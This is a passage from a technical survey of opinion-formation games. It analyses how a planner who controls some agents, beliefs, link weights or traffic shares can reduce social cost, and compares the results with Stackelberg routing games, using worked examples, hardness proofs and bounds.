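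$$\frac{s^2}{2} + 2\left(x - \frac{s}{2}\right)^2 + 4(a - x)^2$$

plus a term for the spread of the listeners' beliefs, which does not depend on x. The selfish choice is x = s/2, which makes the last two terms equal to 4(a − s/2)². The best choice for the group reduces them to (4/3)(a − s/2)². No group therefore costs more than three times its optimum, and the controlled agents above cost the same in both outcomes.

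If the planner controls only those n/64 agents, the ratio is exactly 3 under the beliefs just described, with listeners divided evenly between 0 and 1. The controlled agents and those in the layer below already express the opinion 1/2, and each group of listeners has a cost of 1 instead of 1/3.

The worst-case price of anarchy rises when the planner controls fewer layers. When the planner holds a fixed set of agents at their optimal statements, the social cost is still a quadratic function of the beliefs, so the eigenvalue calculation that Bindel and colleagues use for the ordinary price of anarchy also works here. The worst-case value is 5 + 2√3, or about 8.46, if the planner controls only agents at least three layers above the bottom, and about 21.7 if it controls only those at least four layers above. In the worst cases, the highest free agent in a branch agrees with the agent above it,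 and everyone below disagrees with both.

These results are for one way of choosing which agents to control, and a different choice might do better. To limit what any choice can achieve, it helps to find a part of the tree with no controlled agent. A branch consists of an agent r with d layers below it and all the agents below r. For a given d, the branches do not overlap, and there are about 7n/64 of them if d = 1, 7n/512 if d = 2, and 7n/4096 if d = 3. If the budget is smaller than the number of branches, at least one branch has no controlled agent.

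Suppose that all statements must lie between 0 and 1, and that r, the top agent of this free branch, believes 1 while everyone else in the tree believes 0. The agent above r says at least 0, so r says at least 1/2. If r says exactly 1/2, the cost doubles from one layer to the next, as it does in the whole tree, so layer i of the branch, counting r as layer 0, has cost 2^i/2. If the agent above r says more than 0, the total only rises. The equilibrium cost is therefore at least 1.5 for d = 1, 3.5 for d = 2 and 7.5 for d = 3.

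The optimum is never above 0.89 in these cases. It is at most 5/6, 23/26 and 105/118 respectively, which one can achieve by keeping everyone outside the branch at 0 and choosing the best statements inside it. Dividing gives the following limits on what a budget can guarantee:

- A worst-case ratio below 1.8 needs at least 7n/64 agents.
- A ratio below about 4 needs at least 7n/512.
- A ratio below about 8.4 needs at least 7n/4096.

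The limit of 7n/64 is too low. With d = 1, once r says 1/2, each of its eight listeners has a cost of at least 1/8 whatever it says, so the total cost is at least 1.5 even if the planner controls all eight. The same argument gives a higher ratio for an agent further up the tree. Getting the worst-case ratio below 1.8 therefore requires controlling every agent with listeners, about n/8 agents, which brings the ratio to exactly 1.

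The assumption that statements stay between 0 and 1 matters here, because otherwise the agent above r could say something slightly negative to offset r's belief and lower the cost a little. If two branches under the same agent are free, the limits are stronger and hold without this assumption. Suppose one branch has a certain pattern of beliefs, the other has its mirror image, and everyone else believes the midpoint. Because the cost is convex, moving the agent above them away from the midpoint helps one branch and harms the other by at least as much. The planner can therefore do no better than to keep that agent at the midpoint, so the ratio is at least the worst value for a free branch, which is 3, 8.46 or 21.7.

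To avoid this, the planner needs a controlled agent in at least seven of the eight branches under every agent at the relevant height. The table applies this to the tree with five layers below the root, which has 37,449 agents.

| Agents held at their optimal statements | Number of agents | Worst-case ratio | Fewest agents that could achieve a lower ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents with listeners | 4,681 | 1 | |
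| At least two layers above the bottom | 585 | 3 | 3,584 |
| At least three layers above the bottom | 73 | 8.46 | 448 |
| At least four layers above the bottom | 9 | 21.7 | 56 |

The worst-case ratio falls in steps as the planner controls more agents. Controlling nine agents, or 0.02 per cent of the tree, is enough to guarantee a ratio of 21.7, and controlling 585, about one in 64, guarantees 3. Even with six times as many, 3,583 agents, the planner cannot guarantee less than 3, because some agent will still have two free branches below it. The 585 agents are also only an eighth of the number that violate the balance condition.

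These ratios are again for the worst-case beliefs. If beliefs in a large tree are drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected equilibrium cost is about 1.32 times the expected optimal cost, even when no agents are controlled. Each agent's statement then mixes many unrelated beliefs, and the influence of agents higher in the tree mostly cancels out. Large losses occur only when beliefs follow the structure of the tree, such as when a whole branch disagrees with the agent at its top.

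## Choosing whom to control on a small budget

A planner who knows everyone's beliefs and can control at most k agents has to choose the set S of agents to control and what they say. For any given S, the planner can find the best statements to commit to by solving a system of linear equations, one per controlled agent. Choosing S is harder, because trying every set works only for very small budgets. Among 1,000 agents there are about 166 million sets of three and 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. As before, results without a named author are unpublished calculations from the cost function.

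### Raising opinions is a better-behaved problem

Most published work on choosing k agents does not aim to lower the social cost. Gionis and colleagues, for example, fix k agents at 1 to make the sum of everyone's statements as large as possible. On the line of three with beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, the best single choice for this aim is the left-hand agent. Fixing this agent at 1 raises the sum from 1.5 to 2.7 but also raises the social cost from 0.375 to 1.2.

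Even this problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of agents that include at least one end of every link. Suppose that everyone believes 0, all weights are 1 and each agent has d mutual links. If the controlled set is a vertex cover, every free agent hears only controlled agents and says d/(d + 1). Otherwise some free agent hears another free agent and says less. The sum therefore reaches k + (n − k)d/(d + 1) exactly when the k controlled agents form a vertex cover, and deciding whether a network has a vertex cover of size k is known to be NP-hard.

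The sum has diminishing returns (it is submodular), so controlling an agent adds less to it when more agents are already under control. Fixing agent j at 1 raises the sum by the distance j has to move, 1 − z_j, times the probability that a random walk from an agent ends at j, summed over all agents. Controlling other agents first brings z_j closer to 1 and stops some of the walks before they reach j, so neither factor can grow. On the line, fixing the right-hand person at 1 adds 0.4 to the sum if nobody else is under control, but only 0.13 if the left-hand person is already fixed at 1.

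The greedy algorithm picks the agent who helps most, then the agent who helps most given the first, and so on up to k. If returns diminish and adding agents never does harm, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible gain. Polynomial-time algorithms probably cannot get arbitrarily close to the largest gain. For a closely related problem of targeting influence, *Influence in Label Propagation Revision* (2024) proves that getting within a factor 1 − ε of the best is NP-hard for some ε.

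Greedy selection is slow on large networks because its first step tests every agent, so Gionis and colleagues compared it with faster rules. On three small networks, including a karate club of 34 members, greedy selection did best, but choosing the agents with the most links came close. On a network of 45,329 authors, favouring authors with many links and low initial opinions clearly beat using links alone. On another network of 635,585 authors, the two rules did equally well because the best-connected authors also tended to have low initial opinions.

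### Social cost can have rising returns

Controlling more agents does not always have diminishing returns. On the line of three, holding one end at its optimal statement reduces the social cost by 0.0194, and holding the other end as well reduces it by a further 0.0222. Under the best commitment, the second reduction is still larger than the first, at 0.0217 against 0.0200.

The difference is much larger when leaders share an audience. In the earlier example where L believes 1, M believes 1/2 and thirty followers believe 0, controlling M alone saves nothing, but it saves 3.1 once L is controlled. In the more extreme example, where two leaders share 10,000 followers who are barely attached to their own beliefs, controlling one leader saves about 0.5 and controlling both saves about 97.5.

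The greedy algorithm can therefore perform very badly. For example, the network with those two leaders might also contain two separate one-way stars, each with a centre who believes 1 and three leaves who believe 0. Controlling the centre of a small star saves 0.9. With a budget of two, greedy selection picks the two small centres and reduces the social cost from 102.5 to 100.7, whereas controlling the two leaders would reduce it to about 5. With more followers who are less attached to their beliefs, and milder disagreement in the small stars, the greedy share of the possible saving can be arbitrarily close to zero. Testing pairs of agents at each step would fix this example, but not one with three leaders who share an audience.

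### How hard the social-cost problem is

There seems to be no published hardness or approximation result for minimising the social cost itself. The closest work is *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* by Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in which a planner chooses k "stooges" and makes each one either completely stubborn or completely compliant. The planner aims to minimise or maximise either the average squared distance between people's statements and the mean of their private beliefs, or the spread of the statements, which they call polarization. They prove that all four problems are NP-hard and show that diminishing returns do not hold. A greedy method without a guarantee still had large effects in their experiments. On a Twitter network discussing the war in Ukraine, 50 stooges could raise the average squared distance by 208 per cent or lower it by 51 per cent. But their measures leave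 out people's discomfort, and the planner cannot make stooges state any opinion it likes.

A direct argument gives a stronger result for the social cost. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the lowest that k controlled agents can achieve. The argument starts from the exact cover problem. Given n items and a list of triples of items, the problem is to decide whether some n/3 of the triples contain every item exactly once. This is NP-hard even if no item appears in more than three triples.

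To turn the puzzle into an opinion game, create these agents, with all weights equal to 1:

- an agent for each triple, who believes 0 and listens to nobody;
- an agent for each item, who believes 1 and listens to the triples that contain the item;
- P followers for each item, who believe 0 and listen only to that item's agent.

Suppose the budget is n/3 and an exact cover exists. The planner controls the triples in the cover and has each say −1. Every item's agent then hears −1 once, which cancels its own belief, so it says 0. The followers also say 0 and have no discomfort. The total discomfort is 1 for each controlled triple and 2 for each item, or 7n/3.

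If there is no exact cover, controlling n/3 agents always leaves out some item, because a controlled triple reaches three items and a controlled item only one. The agent for that item hears only zeros and expresses an opinion of at least 1/4, so each of its followers has a cost of at least 1/32. With P = 7,500n, the social cost is then at least 234n, about 100 times as much as when a cover exists. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the lowest cost would therefore determine whether an exact cover exists, and a larger P gives the same result for any other factor.

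This difficulty depends on one-way influence. If all influence is mutual, the outcome with nobody controlled is already within a factor of 9/8 of the optimum, so a poor choice of S does little harm. The argument does not show whether a method other than greedy selection can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible saving.

### Where simple rules fail

With a budget of one, the planner can find the best agent exactly by testing each in turn. Let z be the equilibrium without control, and let g_i be the probability that a random walk from agent i reaches agent a, with g_a = 1. For each agent i, add up the gaps to its listeners, b_i = Σ_{j≠i} w_ji(z_i − z_j). The most that controlling a alone can save is

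$$\frac{\left(\sum_i g_i b_i\right)^2}{K(g)}$$

where K(g) is the social cost if everyone believed 0 and each agent i said g_i. The numerator measures how much people's listeners would gain if a moved, including the listeners of those who would follow a. The denominator measures how much discomfort the move itself causes.

In the star with 100 leaves, the centre has b = 50, the leaves have b = 0 and K(g) is 51. Controlling the centre therefore saves 2,500/51, or about 49, and controlling a leaf saves nothing. On the line of three, the middle person's gaps to the two listeners are 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel. The middle person would also pull the two ends by equal amounts, one towards a lower cost and the other towards a higher one, so controlling the middle person saves nothing. Controlling either end saves 0.02.

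Simpler rules use only the weights. One is to pick the agents with the most listeners. Another, closer to the strategy that Chen and colleagues sketch, is to pick the agents with the highest imbalance, R_i/T_i, the ratio of the influence an agent exerts to its total weight. The table compares both rules with the best single choice. In every star, the leaves believe 0, and the centre believes 1 unless the table gives another belief.

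| Network | Most listeners | Highest imbalance | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three, beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 | Middle: saves 0 | Middle: saves 0 | Either end: saves 0.02 |
| Mutual star with 100 leaves, one-way star with 20 | Mutual centre: saves under 0.005 | One-way centre: saves 9.1 | One-way centre: saves 9.1 |
| One-way star with 100 leaves whose centre believes 0, one-way star with 20 | Larger star's centre: saves 0 | Larger star's centre: saves 0 | Smaller star's centre: saves 9.1 |
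| Leaders L and M with thirty shared followers | L and M tie | L and M tie | L: saves 10.7 |

Choosing agents by their number of listeners works badly when an agent with a large audience also listens to it. The imbalance corrects for that, but it ignores beliefs, so it may pick a leader who already agrees with every follower. It also counts only direct listeners. In the tree with eight listeners per agent and five layers below the root, where only the root believes 1, an agent just below the root has the same imbalance as one just above the bottom layer. Controlling the higher agent saves 14.5, compared with about 0.01 for the lower one.

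For larger budgets, it is sensible to run the greedy algorithm with the best commitment at every step, then try swapping members of S for agents outside it, and test as a group any leaders who share many followers. This procedure has no guarantee, but it would avoid all the failures in the table.

### Changing beliefs instead of statements

A planner might try to change what people believe instead of dictating what they say. This is much easier if the aim is to raise the sum of opinions. Each person's equilibrium statement is a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, with weights that depend only on the network, so changing one person's belief does not affect how much changing another's would raise the sum.

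*Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) finds the best k people exactly by ranking each person i by ρ_i(1 − s_i). This is how much the sum of everyone's statements rises when i's belief s_i is changed to 1. The centrality ρ_i is the total weight of i's belief in everyone's statements. To compute the centralities without inverting a matrix, the method gives every person one unit. Each person keeps a share equal to the weight on their own belief and passes the rest to the people they listen to, who do the same. A person's centrality is the total amount they keep. The method works on networks with tens of millions of people.

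When influence is mutual and everyone puts the same weight on their own belief, the network doesn't affect the best choice. Gionis and colleagues show that the sum of statements then equals the sum of beliefs, so the best choice is the k people with the lowest beliefs. With one-way influence, the choice matters more. *How Effectively Can We Form Opinions?* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2014) compares the optimal choice with three standard rules, including counting links, on networks of about 2,000 people from Google+, Twitter and Wikipedia. The optimal choice did between 1.47 and 1.72 times as well, on average, as the best of the three. The paper also shows that other aims are harder. For example, maximising the number of people whose opinion exceeds a threshold is as hard as finding the densest group of k agents in a network, for which no efficient exact method exists unless P =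 NP.

For the social cost, changing beliefs and fixing statements turn out to be equivalent if discomfort still counts from the original beliefs. Suppose the planner wants agent i to say z_i. Giving the agent the belief

$$s'_i = \frac{T_i z_i - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} z_j}{w_{ii}}$$

makes z_i the agent's own best response, and everyone else responds to the statement as before. On the line of three, the best commitment for the left-hand person is 0.35, and a belief of 0.16 would produce it. Choosing whose beliefs to change is therefore exactly as hard as choosing whose statements to fix. The equivalence breaks down if beliefs have limits, because the required s'_i may lie outside them. It also breaks down if discomfort counts from the new beliefs. In the star, a planner who really persuaded the centre to believe 0 would bring the social cost to 0 rather than 0.98.

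Economists who study targeted interventions in network games usually limit the total size of the changes rather than the number of people targeted. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025) consider a planner with a fixed budget who adjusts players' incentives over time to maximise average welfare at equilibrium. They prove that a unique best intervention exists in the limit of infinitely many players, and that it is nearly optimal in large finite networks. For quadratic payoffs, they split the network into patterns, much like the eigenvectors behind the 9/8 bound, and find that the best intervention within each pattern rescales the existing differences among the players.

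The opinion game behaves in the same way when influence is mutual and everyone puts weight 1 on their own belief. To reach the social optimum, the planner shrinks the part of the beliefs that follows a pattern with eigenvalue λ by a share λ/(2(1 + λ)). On the line of three, λ is 2, so the share is 1/3. The planner changes the beliefs from 0, 1/2 and 1 to 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and people then say 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Finding the best new beliefs is a convex problem, and therefore easy, when the only limit is on the sum of squared changes. It becomes hard when the planner can change the beliefs of only a limited number of people.

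### Changing how open people are

A planner could also leave beliefs alone and change how much weight people put on them. Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*, choose each person's resistance to influence, within given limits, to minimise the sum of opinions. The problem is not convex, although an earlier version of their work treated it as if it were. They prove that it is still solvable, because any choice that cannot be improved by changing one person's resistance is the best overall. Their algorithm starts with everyone at their highest resistance and changes each person's resistance at most once. It solved networks of up to about 65 million people. If the planner may change the resistance of only k people, the problem becomes NP-hard, again by a reduction from vertex cover.

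Elections depend more on the median opinion than on the sum. In *Countering Election Sway*, Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025) change the resistance of k people to raise the median. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best result to within any factor unless P = NP, but they can solve the problem exactly on directed trees.

Changing a person's resistance is less powerful than fixing their statement, because it can only move the statement between their own belief and the average of what they hear. It can still reach the optimum on the line of three, where the two ends say 1/3 and 2/3 if they put two thirds of their weight on the middle person instead of half. On the star it doesn't help. The centre hears nobody, so it says 1 however open it is. Each leaf has no listeners and already says what minimises its own discomfort, so any change to its statement raises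 the social cost, as long as discomfort is still measured with the original weights.

### Adding links

Bindel and colleagues study a planner who adds links so that some people hear opinions they did not hear before. Because each new link adds a term to the social cost, it cannot lower the social optimum, but it can lower the equilibrium cost by making influential people listen to others. Bindel and colleagues prove that new links can reduce the equilibrium cost by at most a factor equal to the original network's price of anarchy, which is at most 9/8 if influence is already mutual.

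In the star, adding one link from the centre to a leaf more than halves the social cost, but the cost ratio still grows with the number of leaves. With 100 leaves, the social cost is 22.4 after one link, 4.7 after five, 2.2 after ten and 1.3 after twenty, compared with an optimum of 0.98. The number of links must grow in proportion to √n to keep the ratio bounded, whereas controlling only the centre keeps it bounded for a star of any size.

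Links with adjustable weights can lower the cost much more. Bindel and colleagues show how to compute the best weight for any single link in polynomial time. In the star with 100 leaves, the best weight for a link from the centre to a leaf is about 133, which lowers the cost to 0.99. The centre then gives that leaf's opinion 133 times the weight of its own belief, which is hardly different from controlling the centre.

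Choosing the best links is hard even when they all have weight 1. Bindel and colleagues prove NP-hardness in three cases:

- If all new links must start from one agent, the proof uses the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target t. The agent is the centre of a star and believes 1. For each number a in the list there is a separate agent who believes −a/t. The centre can bring itself to 0, where its followers have no discomfort, only by listening to agents whose beliefs add up to −1. (The proof leaves the centre's own discomfort out of the total.)
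- If all new links must lead to one agent, such as a media source that the planner can show to more people, the proof uses vertex cover.
- If the planner may add k links anywhere, the proof uses the problem of the densest group of k agents. Some agents in the construction listen to two leaders, and their discomfort falls only if new links move both leaders to 0. Moving just one achieves nothing for them, the same kind of rising returns that defeats greedy selection of controlled agents.

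They leave open how hard the problem is when the planner may add any number of links, but give a method that comes within a factor of 9/4 of the best result. It adds a reverse copy of every one-way link. All influence is then mutual, so the equilibrium cost is at most 9/8 of the new optimum. Adding the copies at most doubles the cost of any set of statements, so the new optimum is at most twice the old one, and 9/8 times 2 is 9/4. On the star with 100 leaves, the method brings the cost to 0.99, much better than this guarantee. But it can double the number of links, adding 100 on this star, so it gives no guarantee for a planner with a small budget.

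*Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) compares adding links with changing people directly when the aim is to move the median opinion past a threshold. This problem is also NP-hard, even if all beliefs are 0 or 1 and everyone is equally open to influence. In the experiments, changing people often looks more effective than adding links when each budget is a share of the people or links available. When changing someone with a larger audience uses more of the budget, adding links becomes competitive and often uses less. On a network of political blogs, one method reversed the majority by adding about 11 per cent more links, while none of the tested methods for changing people succeeded. On other real networks, reversing the majority took up to 27 per cent more links, which is not a small budget. This matters for the opinion game because a budget based only on the number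 of people controlled treats a celebrity the same as someone with one connection.

### A rival with a budget of its own

Chen and Lu replace the single planner with two players in a zero-sum game, where the first wants the sum of opinions to be low and the second wants it to be high. The first player chooses k agents and sets their beliefs to −1. The second then chooses k agents, who may include some the first player chose, and sets their beliefs to 1.

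The best agent to choose can change when a rival can overwrite the choice. Suppose there are four agents who all believe 0, and each player may change one agent's belief. The first player wants a low sum of statements and the rival wants a high one. Agents 1 and 2 listen to nobody. Agent 3 puts 30 per cent of its weight on agent 1, and agent 4 puts 20 per cent on agent 1 and 30 per cent on agent 2. The sum of statements is then 1.5s₁ + 1.3s₂ + 0.7s₃ + 0.5s₄, where sᵢ is agent i's belief. Without a rival, the first player would set agent 1's belief to −1, which brings the sum to −1.5. If there is a rival, agent 1 is the worst choice, because the rival overwrites it and the sum ends at 1.5. The best choice is agent 3, the third most influential, because the rival then prefers to take agent 1 and the sum ends at 0.8.

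If the rival knows the probabilities but not the outcome, the first player can do better by choosing at random. Choosing agent 2 with probability 2/13 and agent 3 with probability 11/13 keeps the expected sum to at most about 0.71. The rival gets this maximum by taking agent 1 or agent 2, and less by taking agent 3 or agent 4.

A large network has too many sets of k agents to list a probability for each, so Chen and Lu have the first player learn by simulated play. In every round, the first player picks the k agents that would have done best against all the rival's earlier choices, after adding random noise to the scores. The rival responds with the k agents who would raise the expected sum most. After a number of rounds drawn at random between 1 and T, the first player stops and uses the current choice. With high probability, the expected result is worse than what the best fixed choice could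 guarantee by at most a constant times 1/√T.

This guarantee holds when the rival responds to the first player's average behaviour. Chen and Lu describe the rival as knowing the changed beliefs, but a rival who saw the actual choice before moving could overwrite it, and randomising would not help. The method also relies on the sum being linear in the beliefs. Chen and Lu mention the sum of people's costs as another possible objective but do not analyse it.

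A rival who wants a high social cost would give the planner a reason to control agents who are doing no harm. In the one-way star with 100 leaves, if everyone believes 0 and statements must lie between −1 and 1, the social cost is 0 and controlling an agent cannot reduce it. But suppose a rival can control one of the remaining agents after the planner has chosen. If the centre is free, the rival can make it say 1, which raises the social cost to 51. If the planner already holds the centre at 0, the rival can only control a leaf, which raises the social cost to at most 2. The imbalance rule selects this centre whatever it believes, so it works well here, although it is a poor guide for a planner who knows the beliefs and has no rival.

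## What partial control achieves in traffic routing games

Researchers analysed partial control of road and internet traffic years before Chen and colleagues suggested Stackelberg strategies for opinion games. In their models, a planner directs a share α of the traffic and the remaining users choose their own routes. They proved bounds on the loss in terms of α, some of which have counterparts in opinion games. The worked examples and opinion-game counterparts below are direct calculations unless attributed to an author.

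### Two roads between two towns

In a routing game, a fixed amount of traffic, scaled to 1, travels through a network of roads. Each road has a delay, the time it takes to drive along it, which may rise with the traffic on it. There are so many drivers that no single one affects any delay. Each driver takes the fastest route, and the social cost is the drivers' total travel time.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour, for a social cost of 1. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would spend an hour and the others half an hour, for a social cost of 3/4, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. As in the opinion game,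 the loss comes from an externality, because drivers who join the narrow road ignore the delay they cause everyone else on it.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network where every delay is linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic. Like the 9/8 limit for mutual influence, this holds for every layout. Without the restriction to linear delays, there is no limit. For example, if the narrow road takes x¹⁰⁰ hours, moving 4.5 per cent of the drivers to the wide road makes the narrow one almost instant, and the price of anarchy is about 18.

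Suppose a planner sends a quarter of the drivers along the wide road. The others still prefer the narrow road, which takes them 3/4 of an hour. The social cost is 1/4 + (3/4)² = 13/16, so controlling a quarter of the traffic removes three quarters of the excess cost. Controlling half of the traffic achieves the optimum. The directed drivers still spend an hour, as they did without control, so nobody is worse off. In the one-way star, by contrast, the controlled centre bears nearly all the remaining cost.

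### Scale and Largest Latency First

Two strategies dominate the literature, and both start from the optimal traffic on each route, much as optimum commitment starts from the optimal statements. Scale sends a share α of each route's optimal traffic along that route. Largest Latency First fills the slowest route up to its optimal traffic, then the next slowest, until the planner has used up the share α. The reasoning is that selfish drivers will use the fast routes anyway. When the planner controls a quarter of the traffic in the two-road example, Largest Latency First achieves the 13/16 above. Scale puts half of its drivers on the narrow road, where they would have gone in any case, and lowers the cost only to 57/64, or about 0.89.

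Roughgarden proved in 2004 that on parallel roads, which all connect the same two places, Largest Latency First keeps the cost ratio to at most 1/α for any delays and at most 4/(3 + α) for linear delays. Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* gives a short proof of the 1/α bound. Let L be the optimal delay on the fastest road that the planner uses. Every directed driver would spend at least L at the optimum, so the optimum costs at least αL.

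Each remaining driver's travel time is at most L. If it were more, every road at least as fast as the last one the planner used would carry more than its optimal traffic, while the slower roads would already carry theirs, so the total would exceed the available traffic. The remaining drivers' total travel time is therefore at most (1 − α)L, which is at most (1 − α)/α times the optimum. The directed drivers' total travel time is at most the optimum, because none of their roads is slower than in the optimum. Adding the two bounds shows that the total travel time is at most 1/α times the optimum.

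No strategy can guarantee a lower ratio. Suppose the narrow road's delay is almost zero until just under 1 − α of the drivers use it, then reaches an hour at 1 − α. The optimum puts slightly more than α on the wide road and costs about α. The planner can keep only α there, so the other drivers all take the narrow road, which then also takes an hour. The social cost is 1, or about 1/α times the optimum. If the narrow road's delay instead rises linearly from zero to an hour at 1 − α, the optimum costs (3 + α)/4 and the ratio is exactly 4/(3 + α).

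Swamy extended these results. For parallel roads, the ratio is at most α + (1 − α)ρ, where ρ is the price of anarchy without control for the same kind of delays, so directing any share of the traffic improves the worst case. For series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, Largest Latency First guarantees a ratio of at most 1 + 1/α.

For networks of any layout with linear delays, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos proved that Scale keeps the ratio at or below

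$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})^2}{1+2\sqrt{1-\alpha}}$$

*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) extended this bound to all concave delays and showed that it is the best possible for infinitely many values of α, including 3/4. The table compares the two-road example with the worst cases.

| Share α | Two roads, Largest Latency First | Two roads, Scale | Limit for parallel roads, linear delays (Largest Latency First) | Limit for any network, linear delays (Scale) | Limit for parallel roads, any delays (Largest Latency First) |
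|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | none |
| 1/4 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.33 |

Under both strategies, the ratio never exceeds ρ, the worst case without control. Swamy proved this for any planner who never sends more traffic along a road than the optimum does. The proof compares the routes the free drivers choose with the routes that would complete the optimum, which are always available to them because the planner has not exceeded the optimal traffic on any road. For linear delays this comparison gives C ≤ C(o) + ¼C, where C is the social cost and C(o) the optimal cost, so the ratio is at most 4/3. In opinion games, optimum commitment has the same property when influence is mutual, with a limit of 9/8, but not when influence runs one way.

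### Networks where no share is enough

Roughgarden had asked whether some function of α alone bounds the loss in every network. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that none does. In their construction, long-distance drivers, who make up (1 − α)/2 of the traffic, travel along k roads in a row. Each of these roads is shared with a different local group, which has (1 + α)/(2k) of the traffic and whose members can also take a private road that always takes an hour. The shared road takes no time if only long-distance drivers use it, and an hour if the whole local group joins them.

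At the optimum, the local drivers stay on their private roads and the social cost is at most (1 + α)/2. Selfish local drivers move to the long-distance road, since it is never slower. There they gain little, and they delay everyone who is passing through. The planner cannot stop all of them, because local drivers make up more than α of the traffic. The k delays therefore add up to at least about k(1 − α)/(1 + α) hours for each long-distance driver, and the cost ratio is at least about

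$$k\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\right)^2$$

When half the traffic is controlled, 90 roads in a row are enough to produce a ratio of 10. When 90 per cent is controlled, it takes about 3,600 roads. Bonifaci and colleagues also proved that the loss can be unbounded when all drivers share one origin and one destination. Their proof adds entry and exit roads that become extremely slow when too many drivers use them.

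A counterpart in opinion games needs far fewer participants. Suppose ten leaders believe 1, put weight 1 on that belief and listen to nobody. One follower believes 0 and puts weight 20,000 on that belief and on each leader. Any leader the planner does not control says 1, which makes the follower's cost at least 10,000 whatever the follower and the other leaders say. If everyone says 0, the social cost is 10. A planner who can control nine agents, or 82 per cent of the group, therefore cannot bring the ratio below 1,000. With more leaders, the same holds for any share below 100 per cent. The example depends on weighting the follower's discomfort thousands of times as heavily as a leader's.

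A planner who can control ten agents reaches the full optimum by controlling the ten leaders, since the follower has no listeners. If the planner instead controls the follower and nine leaders, the ratio is still at least 1,000. In the opinion game, then, which agents the planner controls can matter far more than how many. This cannot happen in a routing game with one origin and one destination, because the drivers are interchangeable and the planner only decides how many to send along each route.

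In routing games, the size of the network can also limit the ratio. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that on a network with one origin, one destination, J junctions and m roads, Largest Latency First keeps the ratio at or below (J − 1)(m + 1/α) for any delays. With four junctions, five roads and half the traffic under control (α = 1/2), the bound is 21. Opinion games have no bound based on network size alone, since even two people can have an unbounded price of anarchy if weights are unrestricted.

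Bonifaci and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds in every road network by comparing the planner with an optimum that has to carry more traffic. A variant of Scale causes no more total delay than the optimal routing of 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. This factor is 2 without control, as Roughgarden and Tardos proved, and 1.5 with three quarters of the traffic under control. If delays follow a common formula for queues, the planner can instead multiply every road's capacity by this factor and match the optimum for the original capacities.

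The closest match in an opinion game is to increase the weights on links. When influence is mutual, doubling the weight everyone puts on other people makes their averaging formula the same as the one for the original optimum, so selfish agents state exactly the optimal opinions.

### The smallest share that makes a difference

Free drivers use only the fastest routes, so a planner who wants the exact optimum has to direct all the traffic that the optimum places on slower routes. In the two-road example, the narrow road is faster at the optimum and carries half the traffic, so the planner has to direct the other half. Swamy credits Kaporis and Spirakis with an efficient method for finding this minimum share in general.

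The minimum share of traffic that must be controlled can be all of it. In the Braess's paradox network, one route has a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, followed by a road that always takes one hour. The other route has the same two roads in reverse order. A shortcut that takes no time joins the midpoints, so drivers can use both variable roads and skip both hour-long ones. If all drivers are selfish, they all do this and each trip takes two hours. Splitting the traffic evenly between the two original routes would cut that to 1.5 hours.

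Free drivers always take the shortcut. Nobody takes it in the optimum, so the planner can reach the optimum exactly only by directing every driver, much as a planner in the opinion game may have to control almost everybody. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that if the planner directs a smaller share α, the ratio of total delay to the optimum on this network is at least (4 − 2α + α²)/3, which Scale attains. They also showed that on all networks with linear delays, the total delay under Scale is less than 1.12 times that under the best strategy, which is NP-hard to compute even on parallel roads.

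Sharma and Williamson asked instead how much traffic the planner must control to achieve any improvement on parallel roads with linear delays. This amount can be well above zero because free drivers may offset the planner's routing. Suppose the wide road takes 0.8 hours instead of 1. At equilibrium, 80 per cent of drivers use the narrow road, 20 per cent use the wide one, and everyone spends 0.8 hours. If the planner sends 10 per cent along the wide road, only another 10 per cent choose it freely, and the total on each road stays the same. The planner has to send more than 20 per cent there to reduce the social cost. Sending 30 per cent reduces it from 0.8 to 0.73, and reaching the optimum of 0.64 requires sending 60 per cent.

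The opinion game has no such threshold. Unless the equilibrium is already optimal, the planner can always lower the social cost by controlling a single well-chosen agent. When the planner slightly changes agent a's statement, the social cost changes at a rate proportional to Σᵢ gᵢbᵢ, the sum in the earlier formula for the best single choice. Up to a positive factor, this sum is entry a of the vector bᵀ(I − P)⁻¹, where P holds the shares of weight that agents put on each other. Because the matrix is invertible, this vector is nonzero whenever any bᵢ is nonzero, so the sum is nonzero for at least one agent.

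Partial control works differently in the two games because the free participants react in opposite ways. Drivers avoid the roads that the planner fills, which offsets the planner's effort. Free agents in the opinion game move towards the opinion a controlled agent expresses, which spreads that agent's influence. Controlling one agent can still reduce the social cost very little, as with the two leaders who share 10,000 followers.

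### Self-driving cars, advice and selfish leaders

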